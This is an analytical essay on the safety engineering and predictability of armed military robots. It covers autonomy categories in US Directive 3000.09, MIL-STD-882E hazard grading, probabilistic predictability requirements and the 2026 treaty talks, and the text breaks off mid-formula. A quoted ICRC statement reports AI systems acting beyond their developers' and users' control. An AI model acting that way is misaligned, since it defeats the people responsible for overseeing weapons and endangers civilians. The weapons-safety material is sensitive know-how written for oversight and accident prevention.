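# Designing and testing armed military robots for predictable behaviour

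## Armed robots, their degrees of control and the accidents to be prevented

An armed robot is an uncrewed vehicle or fixed mount that carries a weapon, together with the control station people use to direct it. Armed forces use uncrewed machines to clear mines, dispose of bombs, deliver supplies and keep watch, and some of these machines also carry guns or missiles. A crew on board can often stop an accident while it is developing. An uncrewed machine lacks this safeguard, so the people responsible must decide beforehand what the machine will do and have good reason to believe it will do that.

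Much of the vocabulary comes from the United States. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) defines an unmanned system as one that has no operator aboard, may be mobile or stationary, includes its control station, and is meant to return. The definition excludes missiles, rockets and artillery. The return matters for safety because someone has to approach the robot when it comes back, and its weapon may be loaded or damaged.

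### One robot, five tasks

An armed robot might be a tracked ground vehicle with a machine gun on a powered mount, several cameras, and a radio link to an operator two kilometres away. Its tasks are moving, sensing, choosing a target, arming and firing. Arming means removing every safety break and switch except the last one, so that one more signal fires the gun.

A remote operator can do any of these five tasks, and so can a program that follows written rules. A learned component, a part of the software whose behaviour comes from training on data, can also do them, at least in principle.

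| Task | A person at a distance | Written rules | A learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | The operator steers by video | The robot retraces its recorded route when the radio link drops | A trained network picks a path through brush |
| Sensing | The operator watches the picture | A program marks anything warm that moves | A trained detector labels a shape as a truck or a person |
| Choosing a target | The operator marks one truck | A program selects whatever enters a mapped zone | A trained classifier selects whatever resembles its examples of enemy vehicles |
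| Arming | The operator turns a key at the station | A program permits arming only inside a mapped area | Trained software judges that a threat is close enough |
| Firing | The operator presses the trigger | A program times the shot to the sway of the mount | A trained controller times the shot |

Five tasks with three ways of doing each give 3⁵, or 243, combinations, not counting those that mix two ways within one task. A robot that finds its own path through a wood but waits for a person to pick the target and press the trigger is autonomous in one row of the table and remote-controlled in two others. Calling the whole robot "autonomous" or "not autonomous" therefore tells a buyer or a tester very little.

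Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) came to much the same view in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, after a year spent surveying military systems for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They found autonomy in mobility, targeting, intelligence, cooperation between systems and the monitoring of a system's own condition, and they advised diplomats to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of autonomous weapons as a general category. The advice is plainly right for engineers, because they test functions, but it makes treaties and rules harder to write, because it is harder to specify which functions may be autonomous, and to what degree, than to specify which machines are covered.

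### The degrees of control

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target. The dividing line between its categories runs through the third row of the table. Whether a weapon needs approval from senior officials depends on its category.

Under remote control, a distant person decides each movement and each shot. The directive's nearest term is "remotely operated platform", a craft or vehicle under the active control of an operator who is not on it. The 2007 guide uses "remote control" more narrowly, for cases where the operator steers by direct sight, without video. Its broader term, "remotely guided", also covers teleoperation.

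A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software may find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and guide the munition. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who set the tracked robot to engage any vehicle of a given type would therefore have left target selection to the software.

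Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no further action by an operator. Operator-supervised systems also count as autonomous, although their operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the operator is distracted for ten seconds, a supervised autonomous robot may fire on a new target, whereas a semi-autonomous robot will not.

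The directive's glossary does not define "fully autonomous", the phrase that dominates public argument. The Department of Defense defined it in 2007 as a mode in which the robot is expected to accomplish its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention. In this mode, someone would start the tracked robot, give it an area and a task, and leave it to choose its targets and shoot.

These definitions do not require a weapon to use machine learning. An air-defence gun that fires at any object with a certain speed and heading is an autonomous weapon system under the directive, even if programmers wrote all its rules by hand. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most existing weapons able to acquire and engage targets on their own were defensive systems under human supervision, intended to fire by themselves only where people would be too slow. Learned autonomy, in which software trained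 on data selects and engages targets, is a narrower category. An argument against learned autonomy does not necessarily apply to all autonomous weapons, and a good safety record for rule-following defensive guns is weak evidence about the safety of learned systems.

### The dispute of 2026

The definition has changed little since the directive's first version in 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the drafters deleted "human" before "operator". This seems not to change the meaning, because they also defined an operator as a person.

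Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a new policy that requires vendors to let the military deploy their AI models for "any lawful use". The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the rejection as a sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. The same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain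 risk.

On 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for a wider definition that would treat the software "kill chain", the linked programs that carry a target from detection to attack, as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal has some merit. If trained software three steps earlier in the chain has already filtered what the tracked robot's operator sees, the person who marks the truck is choosing from a short list that a program drew up, but the present definition would still class the robot as semi-autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants only to update the existing terms.

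In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what the department would do to limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the new text was due in early September. The definitions above date from January 2023, and the revision may change them. The table of tasks will still apply, because someone has to find out what each of the tracked robot's functions will do, whatever officials call the robot.

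### Verification, validation and the assurance case

Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification. If the specification for the tracked robot requires the gun to lose power within half a second of a stop command, engineers verify this by analysing the circuit and timing how long the gun takes to lose power.

Validation means checking that a system that meets its specification also does what its users need in the real setting. A robot could fail validation even if its gun lost power in half a second on every trial, because operators wearing gloves in the dark could not find the stop button. The 2007 guide covers verification and validation together in its entry for "independent verification and validation", in which an independent examiner confirms with objective evidence that the system fulfils both its specified requirements and those of a particular intended use.

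An assurance case consists of claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two. One claim might be that the gun cannot fire while soldiers are loading it, supported by a circuit analysis and test records. The argument is often the weak part, since it has to show why test results from a clean robot on a range also apply to a muddy one with a bent bracket.

### What must not happen

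All of this checking needs a statement of which outcomes the designers are trying to prevent. The Department of Defense drew one up in 2007, in the form of nine "top-level mishaps". A mishap here is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness or damage, and a top-level mishap is a collecting point for every hazard that ends in the same outcome, whatever its cause. The nine are:

1. unintended or abnormal movement of the system
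2. inadvertent firing or release of weapons
3. engagement of, or firing on, unintended targets
4. damage to the system from its own weapon
5. injury to personnel
6. damage to equipment
7. damage to the environment
8. loss of the vehicle
9. collision of the vehicle

The categories overlap. If the tracked robot's gun goes off during loading and wounds a soldier, the event belongs in both the second and fifth categories. The drafters expected each programme to add its own mishaps to the list.

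From this list they derived 30 safety precepts, which are general objectives that leave the choice of design open: six for programme managers, five for operators and nineteen for designers. They then used interviews and more than 115 policies, standards and other documents to check whether these precepts were already official. Twelve appeared in neither departmental nor service policy, and another nine appeared only in part and only in the policies of individual services. The missing twelve included the precepts that a robot should not fire without a command, that it should be possible to abort an operation and return the system to a safe state, and that a single failure should not be able to cause a serious accident.

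That finding describes the situation in 2007, and it reflects written policy more than practice. Most of the twelve also apply to crewed weapons, and engineers may well have followed them without a policy requiring it. Still, a programme manager at the time could have complied with every policy in the study without encountering a written requirement that an armed robot hold its fire until told otherwise.

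The guide also became outdated in other ways. According to a 2015 gap analysis published through the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), its shortcomings included failing to define terms such as "semi-autonomous system", "human control" and "human judgment", and allowing autonomous systems to take over any function with no assurance of a human in the loop at any level.

A later edition, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), is dated August 2021 and was formally released on 25 January 2022 with the department's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2022). It has 36 precepts, including new ones on software that learns. All of them use "should", whereas many in the first edition used "shall". The new edition gives five mishaps as examples, where the first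 listed nine. It drops injury, equipment damage, environmental damage and loss of the vehicle, perhaps because they are mostly consequences of the other five. The first mishap, previously abnormal movement, now covers any abnormal operation, including degraded performance.

Both editions use "control entity" for the person or computer that directs the robot. The 2021 edition reserves "operator" for a human control entity, so under its precepts a program can give the consent required from a control entity but not the consent required from an operator.

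### Two ways for a gun to go wrong

Both editions list inadvertent firing and firing on an unintended target separately. These two accidents matter most for an armed robot, and preventing them requires different designs.

In inadvertent firing, the gun shoots without a decision by a person or by targeting software. For example, a worn cable may short, the robot may read a corrupted message as a fire command, or a technician may wrongly believe that the robot is in training mode. The fault lies in the firing chain, the sequence of signals and switches between the decision to shoot and the shot. Designers prevent inadvertent firing by putting barriers into that chain and by keeping power away from the gun until late in the mission. Whether an armed gun is a hazard depends on when it is armed. The guide gives the example that "weapons armed" is a safe state, "except to the enemy", during an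 engagement but not during transport.

An armed robot can fire on an unintended target even when every switch in its firing chain works correctly, because the operator or a classifier can mistake a farm truck for a military one. Extra barriers help only if one of them makes somebody look again. Better sensing, clearer displays, limits on where and when the robot may shoot, and tests of how well the operator or classifier recognises targets all reduce the risk. According to the 2007 guide, a weapon without direct human control might strike a target that is no longer hostile, where a person could have noticed the change, but an operator who puts too much trust in the robot's labelling of friend and foe may fire on his own side.

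The wording of the 2021 design precepts reflects the difference. Designers should "prevent" unintended firing but only "minimize the potential" for firing on a friendly or unintended target. This distinction seems to fit the state of the art, because engineers can list and check every state of a relay but can't list everything that might look like a truck.

Directive 3000.09 classifies accidents differently. Its term "unintended engagement" covers the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. The term therefore includes a stray burst that hits a bystander and a deliberate burst at the wrong truck. It excludes a stray burst into an empty hillside, which a safety engineer would consider the same failure as the burst that hit the bystander.

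Letting a learned component choose the target instead of a person most directly affects the risk of hitting the wrong target. It does not prevent hardware faults such as a worn cable, but it does change the firing chain in one respect. Under remote control, the command to fire has to cross a radio link, while under learned autonomy it can stay within the vehicle.

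## What it means for an armed robot to be predictable

A robot is predictable to the extent that the people responsible for it can say in advance what it will do in a stated range of conditions. This depends on the place and the people as much as on the machine, so a commander cannot check the bare claim that the tracked robot "is predictable".

Other fields use the word in a similar way. In its glossary, the American Meteorological Society defines *predictability* as the extent to which people can forecast a system's future states from its past and present ones, and warns that limits may remain however good the models and measurements are. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to the United Nations weapons talks, the ethicist Wendell Wallach (2016) said that nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable and that degrees of predictability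 can, in theory, be expressed as a probability.

Probability allows a more exact definition. Let *p* be the probability that the robot does a particular thing, such as firing on a civilian vehicle, in given conditions. Before the mission, its users state a range for *p*, such as "between zero and one in 10,000". The robot is predictable to those users, for that behaviour and those conditions, to the extent that *p* lies in the range and the range is narrow. Both conditions are needed, because a narrow range that is wrong gives users false confidence, and a range from zero to one is always right but gives them no information.

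### Reliability, determinism, robustness and understandability

People debating military AI tend to treat several related ideas as one. The policy paper *Through a Glass, Darkly*, for example, lists understandability, predictability and reliability among the dimensions of "transparency". The table below uses different versions of the tracked robot to distinguish predictability from four other properties.

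| Property | What it measures | A robot that has it and is still unpredictable | A robot that lacks it and is still predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often the robot performs its function without failure under stated conditions | The gun fires on every valid command, but nobody knows which vehicles the targeting software will select | The gun jams about once in 200 rounds, and the crew plans for it |
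| Determinism | Whether the same input and internal state always produce the same output | The detector gives one picture the same label every time, but nobody can name the label for a new picture | The robot waits a random one to five seconds before moving off, and everyone nearby knows it |
| Robustness | How well the robot keeps working when conditions get worse or differ from those its designers planned for | The robot gets through mud and smoke by taking routes that nobody foresaw | The robot stops whenever mud covers a camera |
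| Understandability | How well people can grasp why the robot acts as it does | The designers can explain the rule "mark anything warm that moves", but not what will walk past | Nobody can explain the detector's labels, but its error rate has stayed the same for years on the same stretch of road |

Wallach told the UN talks that predictability needed defining only because reliability no longer suffices for machines with growing autonomy and some ability to learn. A conventional gun has few functions, and testers can measure its reliability by counting how often each one fails. Software that chooses among many possible responses can choose a bad one while every component works as designed, so testers who count only component failures will miss the bad choice.

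Understandability is the concept closest to predictability. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats the two together and holds that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. The campaign group Article 36 argues that users who do not understand a weapon well enough also lose the ability to predict what it will do. This is too strong as a general rule, because people made usable tide tables before anyone could explain the tides. But a record of past behaviour is a guide only to similar conditions. A crew that knows only the detector's error rate on dry roads has no basis for guessing how it will perform in deep snow. If they also know that it relies on the shape of the wheels, they can guess that deep snow will confuse it, even if nobody has tried it there.

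### Shells, classifiers and a robot that is always wrong

Two shells fired from the same gun at the same setting land in different places because the propellant, the barrel and the wind vary slightly. A gunner can predict how a hundred shells will scatter, but not exactly where the next one will land. A common measure of scatter is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half the shells land. If the scatter is circular and follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the share landing within a distance *r* of the aim point is 1 − 2^(−(*r*/CEP)²). With a CEP of 50 metres, about 94% of shells land within 100 metres and about 99.8% within 150 metres.

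A weapon can be random and still predictable enough for a commander to decide how far from a school to aim. The commander needs to forecast whether a shell will land too far from the aim point, but does not need to know the exact point of impact. A known rate is not always enough. If users knew that a robot fired on civilian vehicles in exactly half of its encounters with them, they still could not predict whether it would fire on the next one. Knowing the rate makes the next outcome nearly certain only when the rate is close to zero or 100%.

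A trained image classifier can be deterministic and still hard to predict. Once engineers have finished training it and fixed its settings, the same picture produces the same label, apart from small rounding differences between computers. *Predictability*, an online essay on real-time computing, criticizes programmers for using "predictable" and "deterministic" as synonyms, but it still treats determinism as the highest degree of predictability. This works for a timer but not for the classifier. People can find out how the classifier will label a picture by running it on that picture, but a commander has to approve the mission before the picture exists. The label is predictable in principle to somebody who knows every input in advance, but the commander cannot know exactly what the light and dust will be like, or the angle at which a truck will come round a bend.

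A classifier's error rate is harder for testers to forecast than the scatter of a gunner's shells, because its mistakes cluster around particular kinds of image, while scatter is largely independent from one shell to the next. Suppose a classifier labels ten out of 1,000 pictures of civilian vehicles as military, an error rate of 1%. If all ten show water tankers, it probably mislabels most water tankers, and its error rate could be many times higher in a district that receives its water by road. Looking at the same tanker again from the same angle does not help, because the calculation gives the same answer.

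*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists differences between development data and data in the field among the most common data problems of autonomous systems. In its summary of related work, UNIDIR (2021) concludes that such systems will suffer failures that are inevitable but impossible to anticipate, which it calls "known unknowns". "Impossible" may be too strong, since a tester who thinks of water tankers can photograph some, but nobody can be sure of having thought of every such object.

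Suppose the tracked robot's detector labels every farm truck with a pipe rack as a rocket launcher, in every light. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines reliability in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) as consistently functioning as intended. By that definition the detector is unreliable, because nobody intended it to pick out farm trucks, even though its consistency could be mistaken for reliability.

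Whether the detector is predictable depends on what its users know. A crew that knows about the pipe racks can keep the robot away from farms or disregard the label, but other crews will be surprised. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives similar examples. If tests have shown that a camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers know to watch for that error. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people and no test has revealed the problem, they have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

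Wallach's definition would count the pipe-rack robot as unpredictable even for the informed crew, because it requires the expected behaviour to yield "the intended result". It seems better to separate predictability from fitness for use, since a robot can be entirely predictable and still unfit, and a crew that can foresee its errors is much better off than one that can't.

### Predicting the machine and predicting its effects

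The ICRC's 2019 report, based on a meeting with robotics and AI experts, distinguishes two senses of predictability. A weapon is predictable in the narrow sense if people know the process by which it carries out its task, and in the broad sense if they know the outcome of using it in particular circumstances. An anti-personnel landmine, for example, may be highly reliable and, in the narrow sense, highly predictable, since it explodes when anything above a certain weight presses on it. But whoever lays it does not know who will step on it, or when. The same applies to a loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone, that circles until it detects a certain kind of radar signal and then dives at the source. The user knows what triggers it but may not know which radar it will hit or whether civilians are nearby.

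A rough calculation does the same for the tracked robot. Suppose its software, left to select targets, wrongly fires on one civilian vehicle in every 10,000 it meets. On a road with two civilian vehicles a day, it will make this mistake about once in 14 years. On a road with 200 a day, the same robot will make it about once every 50 days. The busier road may also carry kinds of vehicle that the software has never met, in which case the figure of one in 10,000 would be wrong there.

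The ICRC therefore argues that a robot's predictability depends not only on its technical design but also on the environment, how the robot interacts with it and the complexity of the task. Spazian and colleagues, summarising Holland Michel's study, similarly write that predictability and understandability are "not static or universally measurable qualities", and that how well operators can anticipate a system depends partly on their own capacity to understand it. A factory certificate of predictability would mean little unless it specified where the robot would be used and by whom.

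Under remote control, a person chooses the specific target, time and place of each attack. This removes most of the landmine's unpredictability, though the operator still may not know who is under the truck's tarpaulin. The ICRC concludes that having people choose targets is the most effective way to deal with the unpredictability that autonomous targeting creates. The argument is sound for the broad sense of predictability, but it doesn't establish how often operators choose wrongly.

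Wallach is more pessimistic about the machines themselves. He regards autonomous weapons as complex adaptive systems, which occasionally behave in unexpected ways and can reorganise themselves abruptly when they pass a tipping point. Some of their failures come from human error, design flaws, or rare events whose likelihood people misjudged or never considered. Others are what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", which happen even though nobody does anything wrong. Wallach adds that every software fix or new feature can change a system's behaviour in ways that only extensive retesting would reveal, and that nobody can retest a system that is constantly learning.

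His last point is hard to answer, but it applies only to weapons that go on learning in the field. Engineers can train a classifier, freeze it and test the frozen version. Some autonomous weapons do not adapt at all. An air-defence gun with handwritten rules is unpredictable in the way a landmine is, but has little of the unpredictability that worries Wallach. The ICRC makes this distinction more carefully. It considers all autonomous weapons unpredictable to a degree in the broad sense, because their surroundings trigger them, and says that machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense.

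Armed forces have mostly coped with the broad kind of unpredictability by restricting where and how they use autonomous weapons. The ICRC counted 49 of the 154 systems in Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey as autonomous weapons under its own definition. In 2019 it found that existing autonomous weapons attacked objects such as incoming missiles, mostly for limited periods, and that the vast majority did not move. A tracked robot with a machine gun does move, so its users have to predict the conditions in each place it goes as well as the robot's own behaviour.

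### A requirement in four parts

A usable requirement for predictability has to specify four things:

- which behaviours it excludes
- the operating envelope, meaning the places, conditions, targets and times for which the robot has approval
- the highest acceptable probability of each excluded behaviour
- who must know all this before the mission

For the tracked robot, it might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

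The robot may operate only on one mapped four-kilometre road, in daylight, for up to six hours at a time. Visibility must be at least one kilometre, and the road must carry no more than ten civilian vehicles a day. The robot may target only military vehicles. Within these limits, the gun fires without a decision by the operator or approved targeting software in fewer than one in a million missions, and the robot fires on a civilian vehicle in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters. The commander who approves the mission, the operator and the crew who unload the gun know these limits and know that the gun loses power when the robot operates outside them.

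The two excluded behaviours correspond to inadvertent firing and firing on an unintended target, and their limits need different units. A worn cable can set off the gun at any moment of a mission, so the first limit is a rate per mission. A mistaken choice of target can happen only when the robot encounters something that could be mistaken for a target, so the second limit is a rate per encounter. The wording is the same whether a person or a trained classifier picks the target, so a tester can hold both arrangements to the same standard.

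The requirement needs a limit on traffic because the rate per encounter alone does not determine how often people get hurt. At ten civilian vehicles a day, the requirement allows at most one wrongful engagement per robot in about 27 years. For an army using a hundred of these robots daily, that is one every hundred days. A commander may well find this unacceptable and ask for a stricter rate, but testers would need some 300,000 encounters without a mistake to demonstrate even the current rate by trials alone.

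The acceptable failure rate also depends on the weapon. Wallach uses the standard formula for risk, the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, and points out that an autonomous machine gun does far less immediate damage than an autonomous ballistic missile launcher. A state might therefore tolerate a failure rate in the machine gun that would be reckless in the missile launcher.

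One objection to setting such limits for a robot is that it is unfair, because nobody sets them for soldiers. Soldiers panic, misread orders and shoot the wrong people, and no army could say how often to within a factor of ten. The objection is right that a robot should be compared with the person who would otherwise do the job. At the UN talks, Russia's delegate went further and claimed that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm.

 

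A delegate made the claim at the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript, but gave no figures to support it. The objection also applies to remote control, because the operator is fallible too.

Even so, there are reasons to demand more of the software than of a soldier. If one robot misidentifies a water tanker, every robot with the same classifier will do the same, whereas soldiers make different mistakes from one another. Commanders also know from long experience how people go wrong, and they arrange training, ranks and rules accordingly. The ICRC warns that image-recognition software makes mistakes "that a human never would", and commanders' experience with people does little to help them anticipate those. Users therefore need better evidence before they rely on the robot, although none of this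 shows that it would make more mistakes than a soldier.

The last part of the requirement, on who must know the limits, also raises the concern that a robot wholly predictable to its users may be predictable to its enemy. The requirement partly avoids this because it rules out only certain behaviours. The robot can vary its route and timing at random and still never fire on a civilian vehicle, much as shells scatter within a known circle. Its users need to know the limits but not the exact route, and the enemy does not need to know the limits.

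Secrecy will not last, however, because an enemy who watches the robot for long enough, or captures one, may learn where it stops and what it refuses to shoot at. If the robot uses machine learning, the enemy may even come to know more about its behaviour than its users do, and the ICRC says that machine learning's vulnerability to deliberate deception makes the problems of predictability and reliability worse. Armies already accept some of this risk with human soldiers. The rule against attacking medics is public, and an enemy can abuse it, but armies do not respond by making their soldiers' treatment of medics unpredictable.

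### Who demands predictability, and how much

The ICRC bases its demand on the laws of war, which forbid commanders to launch indiscriminate attacks. Commanders will find it difficult to obey that rule if they cannot foresee what a weapon will do. The ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Its official Cordula Droege explained in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons.

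Governments have argued over such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements for a possible new instrument. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft of July 2026 prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons if users cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as the law requires. It also called for the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and for target selection and engagement to be "adequately predictable and reliable".

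The ICRC supported these passages and wanted to go further. One of its proposed additions would have allowed attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. As an example of an object whose status can change, it described a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. A tank does not change its status in this way, so users would not have to predict whether such a change will happen before the strike.

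The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were missing. In his summary of the adopted elements, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, described a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This is close to the ICRC's broad sense of predictability, but his summary did not include a way to measure it.

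On the last evening, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair also settled that a system's capabilities determine whether it counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished, as the American directive does, between choosing a particular formation and choosing only a class of targets. This is the right distinction for predictability, because someone who has chosen only a class does not know what the weapon will hit.

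Several governments prefer to rely on existing law. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. Turkey's delegate joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and that its references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law. The ICRC also derives much of its demand from existing law, namely the ban on indiscriminate attacks, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. These governments and the ICRC differ over whether each state should decide alone when a weapon is too unpredictable to use, for instance in its legal review of a new weapon, or whether a treaty should set common terms.

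More than 70 states were ready by August to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the coalition, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International asked the treaty's review conference in November for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots' as 128 States delay* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and any single state can block a decision.

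The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that an expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. In a statement quoted in ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), it said its concern had grown during the year because AI systems were showing that they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them.

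The ICRC's paper gives no number for "adequately predictable". A treaty could reasonably omit one too, because a figure suitable for a machine gun would be far too lax for a missile. The treaty could instead require each state to record, for every weapon, the excluded behaviours, the operating envelope, the accepted probability and the people who must know them. A state would then have to commit to a figure before using the weapon, and its own testers could find that the weapon does not meet it.

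## Verification by proof before use and by monitors during use

A requirement such as "fewer than one unintended shot in a million missions" is useful only if someone can show that the robot meets it. Trials alone would take far too long, so engineers also use proofs and monitors. Before the robot enters service, they can prove that a part of it obeys a written rule in every possible case. During use, a simple program can watch the complicated parts and step in when the robot reaches a limit. Both methods work well for checking the gun's power supply but poorly for checking the choice of target.

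### How the US standard grades a hazard

The US armed forces use MIL-STD-882, their safety standard for all military systems, to decide how much checking a hazard needs. The current edition, MIL-STD-882E, is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) with amendments from 27 September 2023. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the amendments added reducing civilian harm to the standard's aims. Her list of changes does not include the tables for grading risk. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May, still refers to this edition.

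The standard grades each hazard by how severe the resulting accident could be and how likely it is. A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do serious and irreversible damage to the environment, or cause at least $10 million in losses. The lower grades are critical, marginal and negligible. Likelihood runs from frequent to improbable, with a separate level for hazards that designers have eliminated. A catastrophic hazard is a High risk if it is likely to occur at some time in the life of an item, a Serious risk if it is unlikely but possible, and a Medium risk if it is improbable.

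An unintended burst from the tracked robot's gun could kill, so the hazard is catastrophic, and its risk can be graded no better than Medium while the gun remains on the robot. The standard generally treats a probability below one in a million as improbable, but it measures that probability over the life of an item. If a robot fires unintentionally in just under one mission in a million, the chance that it will do so at least once in 1,000 missions is almost one in 1,000. A programme that used the per-mission figure would therefore grade the risk too low. The standard requires each programme to write down its numerical definitions, so a reviewer can at least find the mistake.

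Designers should first try to eliminate a hazard by choosing a different design. If they can't, they should alter the design to reduce the risk, then add protective devices, then add warnings. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last. Designers should avoid relying on these alone against a catastrophic or critical hazard, and a programme can't record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training.

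### More control, stricter checks

This method doesn't work well for software. Engineers can measure how often relays of the same type fail as they wear out, but a program doesn't wear out and is usually written for one application, so there is no comparable record of failures. The standard calls finding the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best". It replaces likelihood with the degree of control that the software has over dangerous hardware.

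The table gives the standard's five categories, with examples from the tracked robot and the checks required when the possible accident is catastrophic.

| Category | Degree of control | Example | Required checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Software controls dangerous hardware, with no planned opportunity to detect a fault and step in | Software selects a target and fires at once | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
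| Semi-autonomous | Software controls dangerous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | Software turns the gun, and a separate device can cut the power before it points at the crew | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Software issues a command that somebody or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | Software proposes to arm the gun, and the operator confirms | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety tests |
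| Influential | Software informs the operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | Software reminds the operator when the next inspection is due | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
| No safety impact | Software has no control over dangerous hardware and gives no safety information | Software records fuel use | None |

In MIL-STD-882E, the term "semi-autonomous" depends on whether anything can stop the software in time, while in Directive 3000.09 it depends on who selects the target.

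A programme may skip the required checks, but if the software is in the autonomous category and the accident could be catastrophic, it must record a High risk. The programme manager then has to either pay for the checks or ask a senior official to formally accept that risk.

The category is debatable when software only advises. Suppose a program labels vehicles on the operator's screen and the operator decides which to shoot. The operator formally completes the command, but may have only a small, grainy shape and the label "rocket launcher" to go on, in which case the operator is hardly an independent safeguard. It would be safer to place such a program in a stricter category until tests show that operators notice its mistakes.

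Learned components pose a more basic problem, because the strictest level requires engineers to analyse code. They can check that the short program running a trained classifier multiplies and adds correctly. But whether the classifier labels an object a water tanker depends on millions of numbers set by training, and engineers can learn very little by reading them. The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) describe the same gap in civil certification, which assumes that people design the software and can trace its source code to functional requirements.

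The US standard has no guidance on machine learning, as the safety engineer Christopher Green told a defence conference in a personal capacity. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, quotes the cover letter to a 2021 draft of the standard's successor, MIL-STD-882F. The letter describes the existing guidance as "woefully lacking" and attributes this to the assumption that software is deterministic. That assumption is only part of the problem, since even a deterministic classifier can be hard to predict.

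The standard's successor has been slow to arrive. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a new edition would follow only if the group recommended one and a senior council approved it. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), recommends a broader approach, in which developers explain how hazard analysis, performance and data requirements, the method of learning, and verification and validation can together show that a system meets the intent of its users' requirements. This is more realistic than code analysis for a learned component, but it relies more on the reviewer's judgement.

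### Thirty-two cases and one picture

Take the rule "no firing power unless all permissions are present and the link is live". Suppose the tracked robot needs four permissions: the operator has turned a key, the operator has sent the arming command, the robot is inside its mapped area, and the loading crew has signalled that it is clear. With the radio link, this makes five inputs, each of them yes or no. Five such inputs have 2⁵, or 32, combinations. In symbols, the rule is

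P = K ∧ A ∧ M ∧ C ∧ L

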